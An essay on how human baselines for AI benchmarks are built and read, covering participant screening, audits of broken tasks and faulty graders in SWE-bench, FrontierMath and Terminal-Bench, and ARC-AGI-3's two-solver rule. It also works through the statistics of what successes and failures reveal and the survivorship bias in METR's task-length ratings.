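Researchers usually screen participants when a task requires knowledge of the field, but the difficulty rating then applies to people who pass the screening. *WebGames* (2025) recruited 20 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and accepted only those who described themselves as having good web literacy. They scored 95.7%, which is a fair estimate for people who consider themselves good with the web, but the general public might do worse.

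Even a qualifying stage that few people fail can disproportionately remove those with little prior knowledge. In *REVERSIM* (2023), a study of how people work out the function of electronic circuits, 109 people began and ten dropped out, mostly during the qualification phase. The median score for prior knowledge was 0.31 among those who left and 0.75 among those who finished. Losing so few people can't have changed the results much, but a stricter test would have removed more of the people who knew least.

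Suppose 40 out of 100 programmers know a certain tool, and 90% of those 40 can solve a task that uses it, compared with 20% of the other 60. The success rate is 48% for the whole group and 90% if the benchmark's builder screens out everyone who doesn't know the tool. Both figures are correct, but a builder who publishes the 90% as the success rate of "professional programmers" makes the task look much easier than it is for most of them.

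Researchers can instead let everyone take part, ask them beforehand how well they know the field and the tools, and report a success rate for each level of familiarity. This needs many more participants. METR's suite averages fewer than four successful attempts per task, which is too few to split into groups.

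## How can broken tasks and faulty graders be told from hard tasks?

A participant can have the right expertise, know the tools, work to the end and still fail because the task or its grader is broken. Suppose a skilled programmer attempts the data-conversion task and follows every rule that the example files show. Any of these faults could turn that sound attempt into a failure:

| Fault | What happens | Who fails because of it |
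|---|---|---|
| Crashed environment | The machine goes down and takes the script with it | Usually one participant |
| Missing file | One example file never reaches the machine, so nobody can infer one of the rules | Everyone on that setup |
| Ambiguous instruction | The instructions don't mention empty fields. The participant drops them, but the grader expects them | Everyone who guesses differently from the builder |
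| Wrong answer key | The builder made a mistake in the file that the grader uses for comparison | Everyone who gets the task right |
| Over-strict test | The grader compares the files character by character, so fields in a different order count as errors | Everyone who picks another order |

A crash is the easiest fault to deal with because it leaves a trace in the logs, and the builder can give the task to someone else (or rerun it, if an AI system was working on it). The other faults affect one participant after another. If ten people fail, the pass/fail record doesn't show whether the task is impossible or only a few people in a hundred can solve it.

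Some faults depend on the machine. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks independently, reports that it leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 bug repairs because they don't run reliably on its machines, for example because their tests need network access. AI systems had already solved 11 of the 16 on another group's setup. Anyone who saw only Epoch's failures on those 11 might have thought they were hard.

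### What recent audits found

Each task in SWE-bench Verified consists of a description of a bug and the code that contains it. A new fix counts if it passes hidden tests taken from the project's original fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidate tasks and keeping 500.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company went back to 138 of those tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of them:

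- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix doesn't need. One task asks for a diagram tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a fix that works but uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description didn't ask for. One original fix had dealt with three problems in a mathematical function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
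- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model struggled with them. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%, still above the 5–10% that Epoch had estimated earlier. More than half of the tasks that looked hardest were broken, so a benchmark builder who ranks tasks by how often people fail should expect to find many of the defects among the tasks people fail most often.

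OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later that year audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the AI systems' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two ways. In the first review, AI agents investigated each task in its working environment and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In the second, five engineers examined each task and formed a view before they saw the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

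AI systems can still pass some tasks that are broken in this sense. The best systems passed 80.3% of the public tasks, which couldn't happen if 30% were impossible. Some defects make tasks too easy because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. For 9.4% of the public tasks, this was the defect the engineers named most often. A system can also pass an overly strict test if it guesses the required detail or saw the original fix in training.

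Mathematics problems have more clear-cut answers, but they are no less prone to errors. FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* put the final figure at 42%, or 147 of the original 350 problems. The human review therefore raised the total instead of dismissing the AI reviewers' flags as false alarms.

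Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computing tasks for AI agents, in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026). People and AI systems had reviewed the tasks extensively before release, but 28 still needed repair, some for more than one defect. In 57% of these, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 43%, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the task was released. In 29%, the environment was at fault, mostly because it allowed too little memory, disk space or time.

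Of the 28 tasks, 19 were rated hard and only two easy. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents, and the two weakest gained nothing from the repairs, probably because they would have failed most of these tasks anyway. Likewise, if the participants in a human baseline aren't good enough to solve a task, their failures can't show whether it is also broken.

### Replaying a known solution

The easiest check is to run a solution that the builder believes is correct through the same environment and grader that participants will use. If it fails, something is broken, and human failures on the task aren't evidence of difficulty until someone fixes the problem.

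Buchanan and colleagues rebuilt each task and ran its reference solution to find tasks that outside changes had broken. They relied on this check because their cheaper AI reviewers often disagreed about which tasks those were. Where a time or memory limit was too tight, they raised it to at least one and a half times what the reference solution needed. A package change can break a solution that once worked, so a builder whose baseline runs for months should repeat the check.

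It also helps to test the grader on an attempt that should fail, since a grader that passes everything will pass the reference solution too. Before people tried the games in *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation replayed recordings under both winning and losing conditions. It also had a program press buttons at random for up to a million steps, to check that nobody could complete the later levels by luck.

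A replay can't detect every fault, because the same person often writes the reference solution and the tests. The original fix for the diagram tool passes because it contains `get_annotation`, the function that the tests import. If a mathematician miscalculates an answer and stores it as the key, the answer will match the key. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing benchmarks, gives the example of a grader whose tolerance is too strict. The fault shows up only when someone submits a correct output in a different order. The builder therefore needs a second solution from someone who hasn't seen the first.

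### Having someone solve the task from the instructions

Someone testing whether a task can be solved should get the same instructions and tools as the participants. One genuine success then rules out a missing file, an impossible requirement and a grader that rejects everything. METR accepted one success per task, while the ARC Prize Foundation required at least two out of ten members of the public to finish every level of an environment.

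A success shows that a task is sound only if the solver worked from the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A person who had worked on the project could pass in the same way, and so could a colleague of the task's author who knew what the grader expected.

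One success doesn't prove that a task is sound, even if the solver had no inside knowledge. If the instructions can be read two ways, the solver may happen to choose the reading the builder intended, while half of the later participants choose the other.

### Finding out where attempts stop

When few or no participants succeed, the builder can look at how far they got. In *ARC-AGI-3*, for example, each environment has at least six levels, which players must complete in order. If fewer than two of the ten participants finish an environment, the foundation sends it back to its developer and reports what share of participants completed each level.

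Suppose ten people start an environment and nine of them complete the third level, but only one completes the fourth. Evidently the first three levels work, and the participants understand the controls and are trying. Completion rates alone can't show whether the fourth level has a bug, depends on a rule the game never makes clear, or is just much harder than the third.

Replays can often show whether a level is broken, unclear, or hard, because they record every step a player took. If most players try the right move and nothing happens, the level probably has a bug. If they never try it because nothing on the screen suggests it is possible, the rule is unclear. If they use the rule correctly but can't find a sequence of moves that works, the level is hard.

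A builder who wants to measure difficulty would fix broken tasks and faulty graders but keep hard tasks. The foundation also sends back levels with unintended jumps in difficulty, because it wants environments that are easy for people. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore applies only to those that passed this filter. The published and private sets together contain 135 of the 414 candidates, although the foundation may have left some out for other reasons.

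Most benchmark tasks don't come in levels, but a builder can often divide them into stages afterwards. On the data-conversion task, the stages might be opening the files, writing a script that runs, converting the examples correctly and passing the hidden tests. If eight out of ten people convert all the examples correctly and then fail the hidden tests, the builder has reason to check the tests, which may cover a rule that no example shows.

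### Reading the recordings

A task can be defective even when a failed attempt at it contains a mistake, but reviewers who find the mistake often blame the participant. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) offers reviewers a better question: would most developers working from these instructions produce something that the tests reject? If so, the task is defective, even if the attempt was also wrong for other reasons.

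Recordings can also reveal good solutions that the builder never thought of. The AI company Anthropic describes a task in which its model Opus 4.5 had to book a flight under an airline's rules. The model found a loophole that got the customer a better result, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

AI reviewers can read far more recordings than people can, but they miss some broken tasks and flag some sound ones. Buchanan and colleagues compared their automated reviews with the final list of 28 repaired tasks. The reviews had caught 20 of the 28 (71.4%) but had also flagged 15 tasks that were not repaired, so 57.1% of the flagged tasks were on the list. This is accurate enough to decide which tasks a person should look at first.

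### How often do graders reject good work?

A builder can measure a grader's error rate by giving it work already known to be good. METR did this as part of a study of AI-written code, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by AI systems, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. METR mixed the two sets together and didn't tell the maintainers which were which.

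The maintainers approved 68% of the 47 old patches, so they rejected about a third of the work their own projects had once accepted. With so few patches, the true approval rate could be from about 54% to 80%. Many of the rejected patches must have been nearly acceptable, because on average the maintainers rated the old patches as 90% of the way to being acceptable. They also worked without their usual automatic checks, and a project's standards can change over the years.

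METR corrects for this by dividing the AI systems' approval rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The same correction could apply to a human baseline that people grade by hand. It assumes that reviewers reject sound work equally often whoever wrote it, and that they never approve bad work. But it can't correct an individual result. The contractor who scored 0.25 for the reweighting job on METR's own code may have done poor work or had a strict reviewer.

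The benchmark's automated grader passes all of the original patches, as expected, because its tests were accepted along with them. To check whether the grader wrongly rejects other solutions, METR had maintainers review 31 AI-written patches that it had failed, covering 27 tasks. The grader had rejected valid patches on only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%).

This is compatible with OpenAI's 59.4%, even though it looks much better. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR's 27 were not selected for difficulty, though they were not a random sample either. One in 27 is also consistent with a true rate as high as 19%, so it does not rule out the 16% that OpenAI's findings imply for the whole benchmark. The maintainers were also judging whether they would accept a patch, so they may have rejected some that worked but were badly written.

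### Removing tasks that people fail

Some benchmark builders use human failures to decide which tasks are defective, without checking why people failed. METR cut its one-step tasks from 71 to 66 this way, removing any task that people failed at least twice. Each multiple-choice task had four attempts, and each fill-in-the-blank task had three.

Whether such a rule removes mostly broken tasks or mostly hard ones depends on how often people solve the sound tasks. Imagine 1,000 tasks with four attempts each, of which 50 are so broken that everybody fails them. If people solve the sound tasks 95% of the time, the rule removes the 50 broken tasks and about 13 sound ones, so 79% of the removed tasks are broken. If people solve the sound tasks only half of the time, the rule removes the same 50 and about 653 sound ones. That is about 703 of the 1,000 tasks, and only 7% of those removed are broken.

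METR's one-step tasks are close to the first case, since they take a professional only seconds. When two of four experts get such a question wrong, the question is probably ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues don't describe the five tasks they dropped, so one or two may have been sound but tricky. On METR's longer tasks, where people often succeed less than half the time, the same rule would have removed much of what the benchmark was built to measure.

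The wrong answers can help settle doubtful cases. If both participants chose the same wrong option, the answer key may be wrong or the question may have two good answers. If they chose different options, carelessness or real difficulty is more likely.

Benchmark builders can often repair a defective task instead of removing it. Epoch corrected 135 of the faulty FrontierMath problems and removed only 12. If only the grader was wrong, the builder can regrade the stored human submissions, and some of the failures will become successes. If the repair changed the instructions or files, the earlier participants attempted a different task, and the builder needs new participants.

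## Why does a success usually tell more than a failure?

A participant can fail because the task is hard, but also because of boredom, missing knowledge, a crashed machine or a wrong answer key. A success has fewer possible causes. Unless the participant guessed, cheated or got past a careless grader, they did what the task required.

### One success proves that a task is solvable

One genuine success settles that a task is solvable, but no number of failures can prove the opposite, because the next person might succeed.

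In H-ARC, 10 of the 800 puzzles went unsolved, but LeGris and colleagues point out that only about ten people tried each one. They expect that more would be solved if a thousand people tried each puzzle or if submissions were unlimited. On nine of the evaluation puzzles, no participant found the answer within two submissions, but a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write thousands of candidate programs solved two of the nine. The answers to those two puzzles therefore follow from the examples, and it would have been a mistake to conclude otherwise from the human failures.

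### How much one attempt reveals about difficulty

Most builders want to know how hard a task is as well as whether anyone can do it. Suppose a builder is unsure whether the data-conversion task is easy or hard for professional programmers. When nothing else goes wrong, a programmer solves it with probability p_easy if it is easy and p_hard if it is hard. Let c be the chance that a confound, such as a crash or an interruption, ends the attempt first, and assume for now that c is the same for easy and hard tasks.

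A participant succeeds only if no confound ends the attempt and they then solve the task, which has probability (1 − c)p. To see what a result says about difficulty, the builder can calculate its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a success, the ratio in favour of "easy" is

(1 − c)p_easy / (1 − c)p_hard = p_easy / p_hard

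The factor (1 − c) cancels. Confounds make successes rarer, but each success is as good a piece of evidence as before. For a failure, the ratio in favour of "hard" is

(1 − (1 − c)p_hard) / (1 − (1 − c)p_easy)

Nothing cancels in this ratio. As c grows, the numerator and denominator both approach 1, so the ratio does too. A ratio of 1 means that a failure is equally probable either way, so it provides no evidence.

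If people have an 80% chance of solving an easy task and a 20% chance of solving a hard one when there are no confounds, a success is four times as likely on the easy task, and a failure is four times as likely on the hard one. If confounds then end 40% of attempts at both tasks, the chance of success falls to 48% on the easy task and 12% on the hard one, so a success is still four times as likely on the easy task. The chance of failure rises to 52% on the easy task and 88% on the hard one, so a failure is now only about 1.7 times as likely on the hard task.

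To use a ratio, the builder multiplies it by the odds they gave the hypothesis beforehand. If they thought "easy" and "hard" equally likely, one success raises the probability of "easy" from 50% to 80%, while one failure, with c at 0.4, raises the probability of "hard" only to 63%. It takes three such failures to outweigh one success, and three are enough only if the confounds affect each participant independently. If the confound is a missing file that affects everyone, the second and third failures add almost no evidence to the first.

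### When does a failure tell more?

For tasks that nearly everyone can do, however, a failure is much more informative than a success, provided there are no confounds. Suppose the question is whether 99% of people can solve a task or only 90%. A success is just 1.1 times as likely at 99% as at 90%, while a failure is ten times as likely at 90% as at 99%.

| Share of attempts ended by confounds | Success, 80% or 20% | Failure, 80% or 20% | Success, 99% or 90% | Failure, 99% or 90% |
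|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.35 |
| 40% | 4 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

This advantage shrinks quickly as confounds become more common. On a task that 99% of people can solve, a confound rate of 5% produces about five spoiled attempts for every genuine failure, which lowers the ratio for a failure from 10 to 2.4. At a confound rate of 40%, the ratio is about 1.13, slightly above the 1.1 for a success, and neither result is very informative.

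With a little algebra, the two formulas give a general rule. A failure tells more than a success when

(1 − c)(p_easy + p_hard) > 1

If fewer than half of people can solve a task under either hypothesis, the left side is always below 1, so a success is more informative than a failure. This is probably true of many of METR's longer tasks, since people often succeed at them less than half the time. METR's one-step tasks are the opposite case, because people nearly always succeeded at them. Those tasks also take only seconds, which leaves little time for boredom or interruptions, so it made sense for METR to act on people's failures.

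So far we have assumed that c is the same for easy and hard tasks, which is often wrong. In H-ARC, a larger share of results was missing on the harder set of puzzles, and some participants in *ARC-AGI-3* dropped hard environments to look for easy ones. Suppose confounds end 20% of attempts on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones, with p_easy and p_hard still at 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio for a failure rises from 1.7 to 2.6, because an attempt that ends early now suggests the task is hard. The ratio for a success also rises, from 4 to 8, so a success is still stronger evidence than a failure.

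Confounds can also be more common on easy tasks, for example if those tasks are long and dull. Swapping the two percentages cuts the ratio for a success to 2 and the ratio for a failure to about 1.2. Confounds therefore leave the ratio for a success unchanged only if they are equally common on easy and hard tasks.

### False successes

A participant can also pass without being able to do the task. They may guess, find a leaked answer, use an AI assistant against the rules, or submit bad work to a lax grader. Let g be the chance that an attempt which ought to fail passes for one of these reasons, and leave confounds aside. The ratio of a success becomes

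(p_easy + (1 − p_easy)g) / (p_hard + (1 − p_hard)g)

which falls towards 1 as g grows. The ratio of a failure doesn't change, because every failure probability shrinks by the same factor, 1 − g, and the factor cancels. False successes are therefore the mirror image of confounds. They weaken successes and leave failures alone.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, someone who doesn't know the answer has a 25% chance of guessing it. With p_easy = 0.8 and p_hard = 0.2, guessing lowers the likelihood ratio of a success from 4 to about 2.1. If participants could choose twice, the ratio would fall to 1.5, which is why METR accepted only one answer to such questions.

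False successes do the most damage when the question is whether a task can be solved at all, because a builder may rely on a single attempt. Suppose 1% of hopeless attempts pass anyway. If the alternative to "impossible" is that 20% of people can do the task, a success is about 21 times as likely under that alternative as it is if the task is impossible. That is strong evidence that the task is solvable, but no longer proof. A second success multiplies the ratio by 21 again, to more than 400, so there is good reason to ask for two. The second adds much less if both people found the same leaked answer or got past the same lax grader.

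Luck is very unlikely to explain a solved environment in *ARC-AGI-3*. The ARC Prize Foundation requires that random button presses solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except for the opening level, which serves as a tutorial. In one public environment, random play gets through that first level once in 355 tries, but a participant has to finish at least six levels for the environment to count as solved.

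Help from AI is harder to exclude. METR threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools, but it allowed such tools on RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores there may therefore be too high. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems build and improve AI agents, had two people attempt each task. It kept them out of the benchmark's code repository to prevent leaks, but it let them use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Their successes are valid under those rules, but they show only that a person can do the task with Claude Code, and the same person might fail without it.

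Sometimes it is debatable whether a success is false. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested undergraduates on 200 ARC-style grid puzzles, each modelled on something from the real world, such as melting ice. Participants had one submission per puzzle, and one author graded all 1,659 answers by hand. Under strict grading, 58% of the answers were correct, rising to 69% when the grader forgave small slips, such as one or two wrong cells in a grid that otherwise followed the rule. Forgiving the slips is reasonable if the puzzles test only whether people can work out the rule. If they also test whether people can apply it without mistakes, the forgiven answers, about a tenth of the total, are false successes.

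The rule for passing can be lenient as well. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes human tests of the second ARC benchmark, in which about a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one grid to fill in. A puzzle advanced if at least two people solved "one or more" of its grids within two submissions, so it could pass this stage before anyone had solved all of it. The foundation later had two testers complete every puzzle in the evaluation sets, which mostly fixes this problem.

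### What can ten failures rule out?

If ten people try a task and all of them fail, the task may be impossible, but it may also be one that quite a few people can do. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^10. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with ten failures, statisticians usually set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

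p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If ten people try a task and all fail, a success rate of up to about 26% is still plausible. A benchmark builder would need 59 people to fail in a row to bring that upper limit below 5%.

The 26% is a success rate for all attempts, including those cut short by confounds such as an unreliable server or the pull of better-paid tasks. If confounds end 40% of attempts, an overall success rate of 26% means that 43% of the remaining attempts succeed. Ten failures are therefore compatible with a task that almost half of the participants could do if given a fair chance.

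Chance also determines who attempts each puzzle. One ARCANA puzzle encodes Kepler's second law, which says that the line from a planet to the Sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Solving it requires noticing that the purple area stays the same size from one grid to the next. One of the six undergraduates who tried it succeeded. Chen and colleagues think this student knew the law, and that anyone who didn't would have had to rediscover it. If the random assignment had sent that student to a different puzzle, the record would show six failures, and the puzzle would look unsolvable.

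### ARC-AGI-3's rule of two solvers in ten

Similar arithmetic shows what the ARC Prize Foundation's requirement of two solvers in ten lets through. If a share p of people can solve an environment, the chance that it passes is

1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9

The second term is the chance that nobody solves it, and the third is the chance that exactly one person does.

| Share of people who solve the environment | Chance that at least two of ten do |
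|---|---|
| 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 99% |

The rule usually rejects environments that almost nobody can solve, and it rarely rejects one that half of people can solve. But an environment that only 10% of people can solve still has about a one in four chance of passing. If developers submit equal numbers of environments that 10%, 30% and 50% of people can solve, about one in eight of those that pass will be from the hardest group.

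The LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* makes the same argument about ARC-AGI-2, which also required two solvers. According to the post, more than 300 candidate puzzles had fewer than two solvers, so the designers were evidently producing many that were too hard for most people. Some other puzzles that hard must have passed by luck, since a puzzle that one person in nine can solve has about a 26% chance of passing when nine people test it.

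Retesting revised environments gives hard ones another chance to pass. If a revision leaves the difficulty unchanged and ten new people try it, an environment that 10% of people can solve has a 46% chance of passing at least one of the two rounds. Revisions presumably make most environments easier, so this is an upper estimate of the problem.

Larger groups have the same effect. With 14 people instead of ten, an environment that 10% of people can solve has a 42% chance of getting at least two solvers. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public environments. Twenty-four of them had between 10 and 15 plays, and the other had 54. Two people out of 14 solved the environment called bp35, and two out of 12 solved sp80. Some of the plays may have taken place after the foundation accepted the environments, in which case they did not affect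 the decision.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 environments is well supported as a statement about solvability. At least two people solved each environment, and guessing can't explain their success.

The statement doesn't mean that most people can solve each environment. The foundation's table lists 342 plays of the public environments, and 145 of those plays (42%) ended in a full solution. The share of players who succeeded was above half in only 6 of the 25 environments and exactly half in another 4. The private environments, which determine an AI system's official score, are harder by design, so the share of people who solve them is probably lower.

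Some of the people who failed came close. In the environment bp35, two players finished all nine levels and four more finished eight. In lf52, four finished all ten and four others finished nine. Since each attempt had a time limit and participants could leave whenever they liked, 42% may well underestimate how many people could finish if they kept going.

A score of "100%" also doesn't mean that any one person can solve everything. The LessWrong post contrasts two human scores that look alike on the foundation's leaderboard. The 98% for the first ARC benchmark was the score of one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles, while the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 combines the results of hundreds of people, each of whom saw a small part of the benchmark. Chollet and colleagues report that people succeeded in 66% of their attempts at individual grids, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. The post estimates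 a success rate of at most 53% on the puzzles the foundation uses to rank AI systems, because about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it.

In ARCANA, 93.5% of the puzzles were solved by at least two people under strict grading, although only 58% of the answers were right. A gap of this size would arise even if every puzzle were equally hard. If each answer had a 58% chance of being right, a group of six would include at least two solvers about 95% of the time. So the 93.5% depends heavily on how many people tried each puzzle, and a larger group would have raised it without anyone getting better at the puzzles.

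Tasks vary widely in difficulty. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) gave people 75 puzzles in the ARC format, and the share who solved a puzzle on the first submission ranged from 12% to 98%. In a panel of ten, at least two people would often solve even the hardest of these puzzles, and it would then count as "solvable", just like the easiest.

Because the two-solver rule filters the environments in ARC-AGI-3, the human figure would be 100% even if most people failed every environment. The foundation publishes this rule and its claim about solvability is true, so one forum user, momom2, goes too far in calling the claim "basically p-hacking", which means trying out analyses until one gives the desired result. But the criticism is fair if someone reads the 100% as a human test score.

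The foundation would need a stricter rule to claim that most people can solve every environment. If it required at least eight of ten players to succeed, an environment that only half of people can solve would pass about 5% of the time, and one that 90% can solve would pass 93% of the time. Of the 25 public environments, only r11l, which all ten players solved, has a success rate of 80% or more.

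## What goes wrong when failed attempts are thrown away?

Successful attempts alone can show that a task is solvable, but they tend to underestimate how long it takes, because the people who fail are often the ones who would have needed more time. A benchmark builder may still be tempted to discard failures because they are so ambiguous.

Suppose five programmers would need 2, 4, 6, 10 and 20 hours to finish a task, and a benchmark builder stops everyone after eight hours. Three of them succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is 3.6 hours. If all five had been allowed to finish, it would have been 6.3 hours. The builder timed every success correctly but still got a task length just over half what it should be. This error, called survivorship bias, arises whenever someone uses only the successful attempts to describe all attempts.

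### Why METR uses only successes

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for leaving failures out of METR's task lengths. First, to make full use of the failures, METR would need to know what share of people solve each task within one hour, two hours and so on, and it could not collect enough attempts for that. Second, METR wanted to exclude failures whose causes don't apply to AI systems, such as boredom or a lack of expertise.

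METR still follows this rule for most of its tasks. METR's second reason for the rule justifies leaving out failures by people who don't know the field. But a qualified participant who is still making progress after eight hours has shown that the task takes them more than eight hours, and the rule discards that information too.

Failures can't always be dropped safely, even when their causes have nothing to do with the task. Suppose there is a 10% chance in every hour that something interrupts an attempt. Someone who needs one hour has a 90% chance of finishing, compared with 66% for someone who needs four. Dropping the interrupted attempts therefore removes a larger share of the slow attempts than of the fast ones.

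Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their rule makes tasks look shorter than they are and so understates what AI systems can do. They expect the bias to be worst on longer tasks and when people and AI systems fail for the same reason. They give the example of tasks that require guessing. If one person in five guesses right after ten minutes and the others never do, METR rates the task at ten minutes. An AI system that also guesses right one time in five then appears to fail at ten-minute tasks most of the time.

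The effect of people quitting is harder to determine. METR encouraged participants to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, which presumably removed slow attempts. But some people gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities, and Kwa and colleagues say they don't know how this affected the remaining times. If the most skilled participants were the quickest to leave for better-paid tasks, the remaining times could even be too long.

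### How much shorter do long tasks look?

A rough model shows how the bias grows with task length. In this model, everyone would solve the task eventually, the times people need are log-normal, and everyone works until they succeed or reach an eight-hour limit. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours per task, so the limit is realistic, although many people stopped sooner.

The model also requires an estimate of how much people's times vary. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that the natural logarithm of the time has a standard deviation (sigma) of 0.78, so about 80% of attempts fall within a factor of 2.7 of the median time. METR rounds this factor to 3. On a task with a median of eight hours, about 80% of people would need between 3 and 22 hours.

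If M is the true median time and L is the limit, the geometric mean of the successful times is

M × exp(−σ φ(a) / Φ(a)), where a = ln(L/M) / σ

φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area under the curve to the left of a, which is the share of people who finish in time. When the true median equals the limit, a is 0 and φ(a)/Φ(a) is about 0.80. The exponent is then −0.62, and the task is rated at 8 × 0.54, or 4.3 hours.

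| True median time | Share who finish within 8 hours | Rating from successes only | True median ÷ rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 99.6% | 1.0 hours | 1.0 |
| 2 hours | 96% | 1.9 hours | 1.1 |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours | 1.3 |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours | 1.9 |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours | 3.1 |
| 32 hours | 4% | 5.9 hours | 5.5 |

The bias is negligible for tasks of an hour or two, but tasks of 8, 16 and 32 hours end up with ratings between 4 and 6 hours and become hard to tell apart. Recruiting more participants doesn't help. With a thousand attempts at the 16-hour task, the builder would have a very precise estimate of how long successful attempts take, but it would still be about 5.2 hours.

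Early quitting makes the bias worse. If everyone stopped after four hours instead of eight, the task with a true median of eight hours would get a rating of 2.6 hours.

The sigma of 0.78 may be too low, because METR calculated it from tasks with several successful attempts. The slowest attempts are missing from that data, so the recorded times vary less than people's true times. If the true sigma were 1.0, the ratings would fall to 3.6 hours for the 8-hour task and 4.4 hours for the 16-hour task.

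One of METR's checks is weak evidence against the model. With a fixed time limit, successful times should vary less on long tasks than on short ones, because the limit cuts off more of the slow attempts at long tasks. METR found no clear difference, but it has few timed successes on long tasks, so it could easily have missed one.

A bias that grows with task length also distorts the apparent rate of AI progress. Suppose one AI system solves half of the tasks that truly take an hour, and a later system solves half of those that truly take eight. The true time horizon has doubled three times, but with the ratings in the table it appears to have gone from 1.0 to 4.3 hours, only slightly more than two doublings. Kwa and colleagues therefore say they may be underestimating the pace of progress.

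This affects forecasts more than an error that applies equally to all tasks would. Starting from a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, Kwa and colleagues calculate that AI systems would reach month-long tasks in about 4.8 years. Halving the starting horizon would add 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

### What happens to tasks that nobody solves?

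The formula gives a task's rating only if at least one person solves it. If three people attempt the 16-hour task, there is a 54% chance that none finishes within eight hours, and for the 32-hour task the chance is 89%. When nobody finishes, METR has no successful times to average, so a METR researcher estimates the length, sometimes with an expert's help.

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) describes this process from the perspective of someone who wrote one of the HCAST tasks. Its first objection, about the measured times, is that a task taking anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would get about the same rating as one taking anywhere from 1 to 100 hours, provided that somebody solved each of them.

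If all times in each task's range are equally likely and attempts end after eight hours, the successful times for both tasks are spread evenly between one and eight hours. Both tasks therefore get a rating of about 4 hours, although 78% of people finish the first and only 7% finish the second. This difference shows up in the success rates but not in the successful times.

abstractapplic trusts the estimates even less. Nobody solved their task under METR's baseline conditions, so they believe METR's estimate came mainly from the hours reported by a playtester, someone who tries out a task before it goes into use. METR had the task's author recruit and manage this person, and paid both of them more if the reported number was higher. abstractapplic says that they were honest and that they trust their playtester, but they worry that others had a financial reason to exaggerate. This would make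 estimates too long, whereas survivorship bias makes measured times too short.

METR's data also lists the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Errors of the usual size could easily produce this reversal. METR's analysis from March 2026 puts 80% of its estimates within a factor of 4 of the true length. If the two estimates have independent errors of that size, and the hard version really takes one and a half times as long, it will get the lower estimate about 39% of the time.

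METR got the factor of 4 by comparing its estimates for some tasks with the times people later took to solve them. This is a reasonable check, but it only covers tasks that somebody solved. METR has to rely on estimates for tasks that nobody solved or attempted, and the lengths of those tasks are probably harder to judge. The check also treats the successful times as the true task lengths, and those times suffer from survivorship bias.

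abstractapplic expected the estimates to have affected METR's main result, so they repeated the analysis with only the measured tasks. The trend hardly changed. They suggest two explanations: METR may have estimated the lengths well, or most of the estimated tasks may have been so hard that no AI system solved them. In the second case, an error in the length makes little difference to the result, because a system with a one-hour horizon is expected to fail whether a task takes 10 hours or 18.

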